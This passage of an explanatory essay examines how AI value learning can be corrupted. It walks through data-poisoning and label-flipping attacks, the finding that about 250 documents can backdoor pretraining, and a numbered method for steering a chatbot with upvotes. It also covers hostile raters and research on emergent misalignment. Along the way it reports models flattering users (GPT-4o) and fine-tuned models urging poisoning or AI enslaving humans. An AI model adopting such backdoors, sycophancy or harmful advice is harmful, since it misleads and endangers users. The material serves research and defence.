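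The technician from the rehabilitation centre, however, can't create new pairs. He can only change the labels that others have given to existing ones. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few labels such an attacker would need to flip. Their main observation is that large datasets are redundant. A reward model that scores answers using a few thousand features can't encode 160,000 labels independently. Many different sets of flips therefore produce the same scores, and some of those sets are smaller than others.

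Kusaka and colleagues applied this method to Wang and colleagues' attack, which makes a model's answers longer. On a dataset of 160,800 pairs, they cut the number of flips by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the model, which lowered the share of flipped pairs from 5 per cent to between 3.5 and 4. The cut was 8 to 13 per cent on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and they could not reduce the flips at all on one of 3,820. On the largest dataset, the attack was also weaker with fewer flips. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, for example, answers grew by 27 per cent instead of 55. The method was tested only on an attack that lengthens answers, and the attacker needs to see all the labels. Even so, the result is mildly bad news for developers who hope to dilute an attack by collecting more data, because only the larger datasets had flips the attacker could do without.

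Yang and colleagues worked from the defender's side as well. In the simple class of DPO models that they study, flipping a label always shifts training by the same fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. Honest data push back against any target they disagree with. The attacker's flips have to cancel that push, so he needs at least

flips ≥ (strength of the honest data's push at the target) / 2β,

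where 2β is the most that a single flip can contribute, and β is the DPO setting that plays the same role as the weight on the KL penalty in RLHF.

In the simplest case, the bound agrees with the arithmetic at the start. Suppose every pair tests the same quality as sharply as possible, all the honest raters agree, and there is no extra penalty for moving away from the starting point. An attacker who wants the model to predict a preference for the harmful answer nine times in ten must flip nine labels in ten. The bound is small only when the honest data contain little information about the target.

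Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. If the pairs differ from one another in many unrelated ways, flipping one adds little to the effect of flipping another, so a small number of flips can't produce the change the attacker needs. This result counts against the claim that value learners are easy to corrupt. A developer could in principle check a dataset and show that a handful of hostile labels can't produce a particular result, but only if that result is specified in advance, and only for this simple class of models.

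Their experiments don't measure how often real datasets fail such a check. In one, they chose 7 of 50 labels to flip, defined the target as whatever those flips would produce, and tested whether their two algorithms could find the 7, which both did. Defining the target this way guaranteed that a solution existed, and the target had nothing to do with cruelty.

### 250 documents

All of this concerns ratings, which come late in training. The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text, most of it from the internet, where anyone can publish. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) examined this stage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

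Researchers pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more text, as is normal. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the text, in which case poisoning a larger model would take more documents.

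If a typical document had 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), 250 poisoned documents would be one in 24,000 of the smallest collection and about one in a million of the largest. The attack still worked on the largest, so the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage. One person can write 250 web pages in a few weeks, and a developer who responds by gathering ten times as much clean text gains no protection. A larger collection also has to draw on more sources, which gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned pages.

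In the main experiments, models learned a trivial behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, and it is probably also about the easiest thing to teach, because a model can write it without understanding anyone's feelings. Teaching a model to work out what would hurt a particular person, and to do that on cue, might take many more documents, and these experiments didn't measure how many. The largest model was also small by current standards, so applying the constant count to much larger models is an extrapolation.

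Rando and Tramèr found that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of exposures, which seems to contradict the finding of a near-constant count. But they compared one pass over their data with two and never varied the amount of clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the same pattern in fine-tuning as in pretraining. An attacker who chooses the fine-tuning text directly controls what the model learns to write. In RLHF the attacker lacks that control, because the chatbot writes its own answers and a reward model scores them. It is still an open question whether a fixed number of poisoned samples is also enough in RLHF.

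The theoretical results on preference data are easier to reconcile with the 250-document finding. Nika and colleagues' attacker wants to control the system's behaviour in every situation, including those where honest data already point the other way, so more honest data can make the attack harder. The pretraining study used a trigger phrase that didn't appear in ordinary text, so another hundred billion tokens of ordinary text wouldn't contradict the learned link between that phrase and gibberish.

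This result is the strongest support so far for the view that systems that learn are more exposed to attack than rule-based ones. An attacker can't change the rule file that runs De Sanctis and colleagues' care robot by publishing web pages. If the same robot used a language model to talk to patients, a stranger could tamper with the model this way, though perhaps only to make it produce gibberish.

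### Narrow backdoors and broad values

For a man with a grudge against one patient, making the robot babble would be useless, but a backdoor in how it handles tea would be ideal. The robot would pass every inspection, serve everyone else kindly, and scald her when he arranged for the cue to appear. He doesn't need a cruel robot for this. Under the definition used here, the robot's behavior is closer to obedience than to cruelty, because it has no goal of hurting her once the cue is gone.

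However, a backdoor can have a narrow cue and still release broad behaviour. With 5 per cent poisoning, Rando and Tramèr's backdoor made models give harmful answers to prompts and on topics that they hadn't seen in training. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the same poisoned data without the reinforcement learning, the backdoor didn't generalise in this way. Reinforcement learning, which makes good behaviour generalise from a few examples, did the same for the bad behaviour.

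Because cruelty can be conditional, an attacker could in principle try to train a model to take on a wholly cruel character only when a cue appears, where no honest label would contradict the training. The attacker wouldn't need a majority, but would need enough examples to teach the model to pursue suffering in situations that the examples don't cover. None of these studies tried this or tested whether a model would give anything up to make someone suffer. They rewarded a mention of a brand, a longer answer, a string of nonsense or the more harmful of two texts.

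An attacker who doesn't use a cue needs to control roughly half of each kind of comparison, because honest people have labelled thousands of them about pain, rudeness and neglect. Only somebody who runs the labelling, or writes the instructions for it, could control that many, as people who think the choice of design matters little have long argued. Hand-coded values look more fragile by comparison, because a single minus sign can reverse them. With 250 documents, or even 5 per cent of the ratings, the technician can't expect to reverse much outside the part of the data he controls.

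An attacker who controls only a minority of the training data could get around the honest majority if lessons about one situation changed behavior in others, for example if a lesson about hot tea changed how the robot behaves at bath time. The poisoning experiments contain only hints about this. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, the backdoor worked well on murder and spread only slightly to other harmful topics. But those models were also learning from thousands of honest labels on everything else, which an attacker who runs the training can leave out.

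## Whether hostile raters and users can steer the feedback

Instead of forging rating sheets, the dismissed technician could apply to work as a rater. If he were hired, his sheets would be authentic, so checks for forgery wouldn't catch him. His influence would depend on who else rates the same behaviour and how the developer combines the ratings.

### Who gives the feedback

In 2022 OpenAI described how it chose the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It compared applicants' rankings with those of its own researchers, graded their replies to sensitive prompts, and tended to reject anyone who agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Contractors could discuss hard cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic was less strict that year with its crowdworkers, people who take on short paid tasks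 online. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. Because it didn't filter them by agreement, it could have accepted a sadist who wrote well.

Practice has probably changed since then, but the basic checks are still in use. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms that collect ratings of AI-generated images mix in items with known answers and keep a trust score for each rater.

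Such checks catch lazy people more easily than careful saboteurs. At one comparison a minute, a full-time rater makes 2,400 a week. Suppose one in 20 is a test, one in 20 concerns hot drinks, and the technician lies only about hot drinks (the figures are invented). He sees about 120 tests and fails the 6 that involve hot drinks. His trust score is 95 per cent, which would look excellent to an employer who never broke his mistakes down by subject. Having several people rate each pair would expose him sooner.

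Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, but did not verify, that an attacker could reach this workforce. In one version of their attack, the attacker submits pairs of pictures to honest raters instead of rating any himself. The raters prefer the picture that looks better, but the attacker has altered it so that the reward model's image-reading component detects something else in it, and the reward model learns to favour the hidden content. Trust scores don't catch this, because every rater did the job properly. The attacker must know which image-reading component the developer uses. The highest success rate across all their experiments, including some in which the attacker chose the labels, was 96.88 per cent.

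Anyone with a ChatGPT account can rate its responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025), 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in a hundred of them voted once a week, a person who voted a hundred times a day would supply 700 of about 5 million weekly votes, or 0.014 per cent. The checks OpenAI has described apply to the finished model rather than to individual voters. They include automatic evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and trials with a small number of users.

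A vote is also hard to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a 2025 study of real chat logs, reproduces a conversation in which a user gave positive feedback for harmful answers obtained by getting around the model's safeguards. The praise was probably sincere, since the user got what they asked for. A developer who trained on it would be rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests.

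In AI grading, the developer picks a model and gives it instructions, and that one model can label an entire dataset. Coyne notes that AI grading is much cheaper than human grading and did about as well or better in early benchmark studies. A hostile outsider can't apply to be the grader, but he might be able to submit material that misleads it. Duan and colleagues didn't test whether their altered pictures would fool an AI judge. An insider could still rewrite the grader's principles.

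### Tay and GPT-4o

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users set out to make it post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft took it offline within a day, apologised, and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of those users were certainly malicious. However, repeating a slur on request does not in itself give a bot a lasting preference, and Microsoft withdrew Tay before anyone could find out whether the abuse had changed it more deeply.

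In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, training did change the model, though nobody meant any harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their votes had probably made the problem worse.

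Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, the other results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

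The trial with users was a weak safeguard because OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes used in training. If those votes push training in a bad direction, the resulting model will still tend to score well on them. A hostile crowd large enough to spoil the training could also spoil the trial.

OpenAI undid the change by going back to an earlier version, but the mechanism isn't unusual. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which used human and simulated users, people consistently preferred models fine-tuned on human preferences. Fine-tuning amplified the traits that people's ratings rewarded, including sycophancy and relationship-seeking (behaving as though the model wanted a bond with the user). *PRISM-X* warns that both could be bad for users in the long run.

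A learning system picks up preferences from the people who supply its feedback, though these may be momentary preferences that they would later regret. Flattery is far from cruelty, at least towards the person being flattered. However, user feedback is worst at capturing harm to people outside the conversation. When a chatbot fuels a man's anger at his sister, for example, only he can rate the response.

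### One person's votes

A single user casts a tiny share of all votes but may be the only voter on an obscure subject. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this using only ordinary prompts and votes. The attack relies on the randomness in a chatbot's replies, which means the same prompt can produce different answers.

1. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model state a false claim in some of its answers.
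2. He upvotes answers that contain the claim and downvotes answers that don't.
3. The developer trains on the collected feedback, and the model becomes more likely to state the claim to other people too.

Hillel and colleagues used this method to plant invented facts, make a model write less secure code, and insert plausible but false financial news. The attacker needed no access to the training data or to the developer's systems.

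The attacker doesn't have to wait for the model to misbehave on its own, because he can use the prompt to produce the behaviour and then upvote it. If the model states the false claim in one answer out of ten, he has to ask about ten times for each upvote, which takes a few minutes.

As with poisoned labels, a general preference for hurting people would be much harder to install, since many users will downvote a chatbot that insults them. In the experiments, researchers changed models' claims and coding habits but did not try to instill a preference for suffering. A developer can also make the attack harder by limiting how much one account's votes count, although an attacker could open more accounts.

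### The attacker's price

How many accounts or raters an attacker needs depends partly on how the developer combines the ratings. Suppose 100 people rate the care robot's habit of waiting for a firm grip on a scale from 0 to 10. Ninety give it 8, and ten hostile raters give it 0. The mean is (90 × 8 + 10 × 0) / 100 = 7.2. The median, the middle score when the scores are put in order, is still 8.

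The table shows how many of the 100 raters would have to be hostile to pull the kind act's score below 5. It also shows how many would have to be hostile to push a cruel act's score above 5, if honest raters give it 0 and hostile raters give it 10.

| Rule | Hostile raters needed to sink the kind act | Hostile raters needed to approve the cruel act |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38 | 51 |
| Median | 50 | 51 |
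| Lowest score decides | 1 | 100 |

If the scale had no limits, the mean would be far more fragile, because one rater could get the kind act rejected by scoring it −300. Letting the lowest score decide protects very well against approving cruelty, but it also lets anyone with a grudge veto any act. A robot that needed everyone's approval would get little done.

Using the median to limit the influence of hostile raters also limits the influence of a minority that has noticed cruelty. Suppose the ten who gave a 0 were the only people on the panel with arthritis, and waiting for a firm grip hurt their hands. Their scores would have no more effect on the median than the same scores from ten sadists, because the calculation doesn't include the raters' reasons.

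Raters can also exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied people who misreport their preferences to get more of what they want. We can illustrate the numbers in one of their examples with a robot that has two patients, Ann and Ben, who each care only about how much of the robot's time they get. The robot can share its time between them or put Ann first, and it chooses the plan with the higher total score.

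| Plan | Ann's time | Ben's time | Total if both are honest | Total if Ann lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ann first | 0.75 hours | none | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Ann and Ben both tell the truth, the robot shares its time between them. But suppose Ann rates the plans as if each minute the robot spends on Ben harms her as much as a minute spent on her helps her. Her reported score for sharing falls from 0.5 to 0, which lowers the total for sharing to 0.5, so the robot puts her first. Compared with sharing, she gains a quarter of an hour and Ben loses half an hour.

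Ann has taught the robot that she is spiteful, though she isn't. With the lie in the last column, her pretended dislike of Ben's care exactly cancels his wish for it, so the robot becomes indifferent to him. If she exaggerated twice as much, the combined score would count each minute of Ben's care as a loss, and the robot would have a reason to neglect him even when it had time to spare. A system could learn something close to spite this way from a rater who only wanted more attention.

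A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by lying, whatever the other raters report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences aren't strategyproof. With one of them, a single liar can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up delivering only 1/k of the total benefit of the best policy, so with 100 raters it might deliver one hundredth.

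A rating rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. According to voting theory, such a rule must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. However much data is collected, that person may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or both options may be nearly worthless to everybody.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then give up perfect protection and propose an alternative that sacrifices less accuracy. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of the robot's behaviour, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows for error in the estimates. Raters can still gain by lying, but collecting four times as many labels from each rater roughly halves the limit on that gain. In the accuracy guarantee, part of the possible loss grows with the number of raters and shrinks only with the square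 root of the number of labels each one gives. Keeping that part constant with ten times as many raters would require a hundred times as many labels from each.

The proof also assumes that the robot can set each feature independently of the others. Ann and Ben's robot can't do that, because time it spends with Ann is time it can't spend with Ben. So the guarantee doesn't cover the sort of conflict that gave Ann a reason to lie. Another assumption is that each person's reward is a simple weighted sum of known features, which fits some robot arms reasonably well but fits a large language model poorly.

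Strategyproofness has a more basic limit as a defence against cruelty, because it removes the incentive to lie, and a sincere sadist doesn't need to lie. In the mathematics, his enjoyment of another person's pain counts towards the total benefit like any other preference.

### A trillion copies of one man

Giving everyone equal weight also requires deciding who counts as one person. Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a short story posted on LessWrong, attacks coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) on this point. CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do once its makers can reliably give it complicated goals. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it as doing what people alive at the time would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would agree.

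In the story, it is 2045 and Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first superhuman AI. His rivals plan to start CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan his brain and store it as software, and he expects such copies to count as human. He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but nearly identical files compress extremely well, so he stores a trillion. He gives each copy one small experience of its own in case exact duplicates don't count. Today's 8 billion people would then hold about 0.8 per cent of the weight (8 billion / 1,008 billion).

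Mitchell Porter, one of the commenters, objected that the C in CEV stands for "coherent", not "collective". He thought the AI would work out the general principles behind human decisions without needing to poll everyone. Arbital also says that CEV isn't necessarily a majority vote, since a few people with a strong objection can outweigh many with a mild preference. This protects a minority from a majority with mild preferences, but Dr. Evil's copies would have strong ones.

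Vladimir Nesov doubted that the copies would do much harm, because even a very bad man's wishes might soften once he knew more and thought for longer. Carl Shulman replied that there was little evidence that reflection changes desires such as the wish for status. Wei Dai added that people also want to see their enemies suffer, and that a little sympathy might not override that desire.

Another suggestion was to weight people by how much distinct experience they have. If a person has lived through 300,000 hours and his copy differs from him by a single hour, the copy adds only 1/300,000 of a person. A trillion copies would then add the weight of about 3.3 million people, or 0.04 per cent of the weight of 8 billion. The commenter who suggested this thought that ten trillion copies would still be enough to outweigh everyone else, but by this measure it would take about 2,400 trillion. The problem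 is that identical twins who grew up together might count for less than two strangers. Another commenter pointed out that people in close-knit cultures would also count for less, while insane people would count for more.

Somebody else proposed counting only the people who were alive at some earlier date. But populations have always grown and shrunk partly through conquest, and one participant noted that nobody proposes adding votes for the Carthaginians whom Rome wiped out. Dr. Evil could also kill everyone who disagrees with him instead of making copies.

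AlexMennen imagined a world in which, without any copying or murder, the vast majority sincerely want a certain minority to suffer eternal torture. He asked whether the builder of an AI should still follow humanity's average wishes. Roko, who had been arguing with him, said he would use his own values. The defences against fake voters don't apply here, because all of these voters are genuine.

Arbital considers a similar case, in which 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. It proposes using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to give a single yes or no to the result of extrapolating everyone's wishes. If the answer is no, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the answer is no again, the AI would shut down. This would stop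 a cruel majority, as long as the contributors aren't cruel themselves.

A tiny minority can be just as dangerous under the wrong rule. Thomas Cederborg noticed this in a bargaining scheme where everyone negotiates over the future and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, which is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1, failed talks are worth at most

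0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary person. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 99 per cent would do better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator.

### Whether a developer may discard a cruel judgment

A majority that wants torment raises the question of why anyone should have to follow raters' judgments. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which lead to different conclusions when, for example, ten out of a hundred raters approve of scalding a rude patient.

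Under what Coyne calls extension, raters judge cases on behalf of the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. InstructGPT worked largely this way. Designers have no reason to keep a judgment they dislike, so they can delete the ten labels and dismiss the raters who gave them.

Raters' judgments can also serve as evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. If the question is whether tea at a certain temperature burns skin, a developer can discount raters who have done poorly on questions with known answers. But discarding judgments merely because they are unusual could remove the one rater who knows that a particular grip injures people with brittle bones. If the question is what the community thinks, the ten labels are accurate evidence that some people approve of scalding, and deleting them would falsify the survey. The developer can record that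 approval without building a robot that acts on it.

The view that raters have authority is more demanding. It treats them like a small legislature, whose decisions bind the developer because of who made them, whether or not they are right. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority, which requires a random or representative panel and a developer who has agreed to defer to it. The technician who took the job to get revenge therefore has no claim to be heard, and neither do people who open a thousand accounts. A sincerely cruel person whom the developer drew at random does have a claim, and his vote must stand unless it exceeds the panel's powers. Coyne allows those powers to be limited, for instance by requiring that a judgment about harm reflect a reasonable view of what harm is.

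Coyne would reserve authority mainly for questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles them. Whether to scald a patient for rudeness is not such a question, so a developer can justifiably reject those ten labels. Punishment is a harder case because a representative panel with retributive views might vote for a prison robot that makes inmates' lives worse than safety requires. A developer who had promised to defer to the panel couldn't call that vote sabotage.

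Many instructions leave the raters' role unclear. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT. OpenAI asked its contractors to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not make clear whether they should apply company policy, public opinion or their own judgment. This vagueness lets a hostile rater pass off a malicious label as an honest difference of opinion.

Screening raters for agreement with the designers makes it harder for a hostile rater to steer the feedback, but it also gives the designers more control. If the head of the company wanted a cruel robot, a rule requiring 75 per cent agreement would remove the decent raters. Coyne also warns that a company could present its raters as independent while keeping the power to overrule them, which would shift the blame for harm onto people who had no real say.

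## What deliberate training on harmful behaviour produces

If the dismissed technician has his own copy of the robot's language model, he picks every training example, and no honest colleague trains the model after him. A malevolent developer is in the same position, as is anyone who downloads a model with public weights. Any of them can certainly get the model to behave harmfully, but it is much less clear what their examples teach it. The model could acquire a habit of spilling tea, a nasty character or a wish that patients suffer.

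### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, discovered by accident that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour much more broadly. They were testing how well language models can describe their own behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The data contained no mention of the flaws.

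GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, but its answers to unrelated questions also changed. Some praised Nazis or called for AI to enslave humans, and one advised a user who was fed up with her husband to poison him. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In their 2025 paper, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and about 6 per cent on a larger set of 48. Without the fine-tuning, it almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the question asked for code. Some openly available models also showed the effect.

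One control that helped narrow down the cause was a set of models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The code-trained models gave malicious answers to harmless questions, such as what the model wished for, much more often than the control models did. Yet a code-trained model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so training on bad code hadn't simply removed its safeguards.

The other control used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, as Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. What the model learned seemed to depend on whether a teacher was demonstrating a flaw or someone was hiding one from a customer.

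In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in each subject produced more misalignment than training on insecure code. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

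Training on sets of 6,000 examples produced mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was wrong. So an attacker who controls a minority of a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the dataset never mentions. This would probably be harder if the training also included thousands of honest examples on those subjects.

GPT-4o itself had been told to write the wrong answers, so those answers might have passed on a bad character along with the bad advice. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader returned only a number, which was higher for inaccurate answers. Broad misalignment appeared again in several subjects. Because a single number carries far less information than a worked example, the researchers took this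 to suggest that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour that the training drew on.

Reward models may be even easier to corrupt than ordinary language models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that a reward model built on Llama never preferred the harmful answer before it was fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful preference pairs. Afterwards it did so 86.0 to 97.3 per cent of the time on seven subjects that weren't in the pairs. Similar training of ordinary language models produced misaligned answers only 1.2 to 8 per cent of the time. A control trained to prefer politeness judged harm as it had before the training.

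This result is the closest so far to a sign flip produced by ratings alone, and it strongly supports the view that value learning is easy to corrupt. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because choosing the worse of two finished answers is easier than writing a bad one. The poisoning experiments also showed that a corrupted reward model works only if the main model sometimes writes something harmful for it to reward.

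### A villain learned from text

One explanation for these results starts with pretraining. To predict text from the internet, a model has to learn how different kinds of people write, including villains. Fine-tuning then strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable. A malicious or mocking adviser is more likely than a helpful one to give bad car advice, so strengthening such a character is a quick way to fit the data, and this strengthens the character's other habits too.

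Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each usually active on one recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the toxic persona, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Some of the reasoning models also wrote about a "bad boy persona" in their notes before answering.

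OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports that training on bad advice also weakens the model's usual character. The feature whose activity fell most is normally active at the start of every assistant reply. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models.

But the results show a mix of traits rather than one coherent sadist. Several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm or satire, where a writer recommends something disastrous as a joke. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did lead to more errors. The misbehaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code wrote more about control and invading privacy, and models trained on bad advice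 gave users more harmful advice.

Nadaf wanted to show that the bad character exists before any harmful training. Nadaf ran identical answers through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, once describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects lay largely in the same few directions, overlapping 657 times as much as random directions would.

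Nadaf then removed those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the original directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

With the directions removed, however, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was training on, so Nadaf may have taken away its ability to play any bad character at all. All the results come from one fairly small model, and the control with the security course didn't work on it. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and the same code framed as teaching material 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a measurement of the first training step, where it amounted to about 7 per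 cent of an effect that both datasets shared.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature analysis on four open models. Strengthening a single feature in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. The model called itself a "harmful assistant" and described cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. To look for text that this character might come from, the researchers searched a million web documents for those that activated such features most, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful machines or people.

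Yet fine-tuning on those stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned unless another model had first rewritten them as questions and answers. Villain stories may therefore teach a model the character without being enough to make an assistant act like it. The link to pretraining is also indirect, because developers haven't disclosed the pretraining data for these four models and Vetter and colleagues had to use a public collection as a stand-in.

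### Harm that spreads by resemblance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think harmful behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data and weakens as questions become less similar to it. They reject the idea of a general evil character.

To test this, they took 822 real chatbot questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They ran each question through a model before any harmful training, recorded the internal activity, and measured its distance from the average activity for the training data. After training, questions closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In the models without harmful training, it was −0.07. If this is right, a robot that learned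 to mishandle tea would also be dangerous with soup, and less so with the telephone, assuming the model represents tea and soup as similar.

The format of the training data mattered as well as the content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short programs that return the same advice, and made similar changes to two other datasets. Changing the format alone cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average, which is hard to explain if the model learns only that the speaker is wicked.

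They also checked whether misaligned models share one direction for evil. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing the direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.30 per cent, but instead removing the direction found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent.

Finally, they compared the trained models with models that had only been instructed to be evil. The instructed models were more harmful on average, and across four models their harm had almost no average correlation with distance (−0.08, against −0.75 for the trained ones). But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after training. For Gemma, it was +0.69 with the instruction. Training a model to be harmful therefore differs from instructing it to be evil in some models,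 but these figures don't show that it always does.

Some of the methods also make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-fitting layer of each network, both of which tend to strengthen a correlation. In every dataset except insecure code, three of the four, the closest questions were also the most open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer.

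The two explanations conflict less than the papers suggest. A model could have a bad character that comes out more strongly on questions like those that brought it out in training. Nadaf's removal test followed the recipe for models trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues likewise found that models trained on medical and financial advice share much the same direction. The real disagreement is about code: Nadaf found that code shares the common directions, Li and colleagues found almost no match between code and medicine, and Wang and colleagues found that code led to the most unusual behaviour. Together, these results look more like several overlapping bad characters than a single one.

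Some results suggest that models can learn to give misaligned answers from data that isn't malicious. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence before researchers describe models in human terms, reports that models fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.88 per cent of the time, and those fine-tuned on scatological preferences 4.52 per cent. Another group found a similar rate, 4.01 per cent, after training on misaligned code. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models. But if training on a taste for odd art can have this effect, a few per cent of misaligned answers is poor evidence that a model has learned to wish anyone harm.

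### Models that don't know what they are

Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, said the misaligned models are "not coherent", because the same question sometimes gets a kind answer and sometimes a malicious one. By contrast, a person who wants others to suffer usually keeps wanting it from one minute to the next. When Li and colleagues added a few random characters or words to the end of a question without changing its meaning, average harm scores varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model.

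In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) asked whether models that act harmfully also describe themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets. Each version answered 350 questions ten times and chose whether a description of a clearly aligned AI or a clearly misaligned one fitted it better.

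| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical and sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

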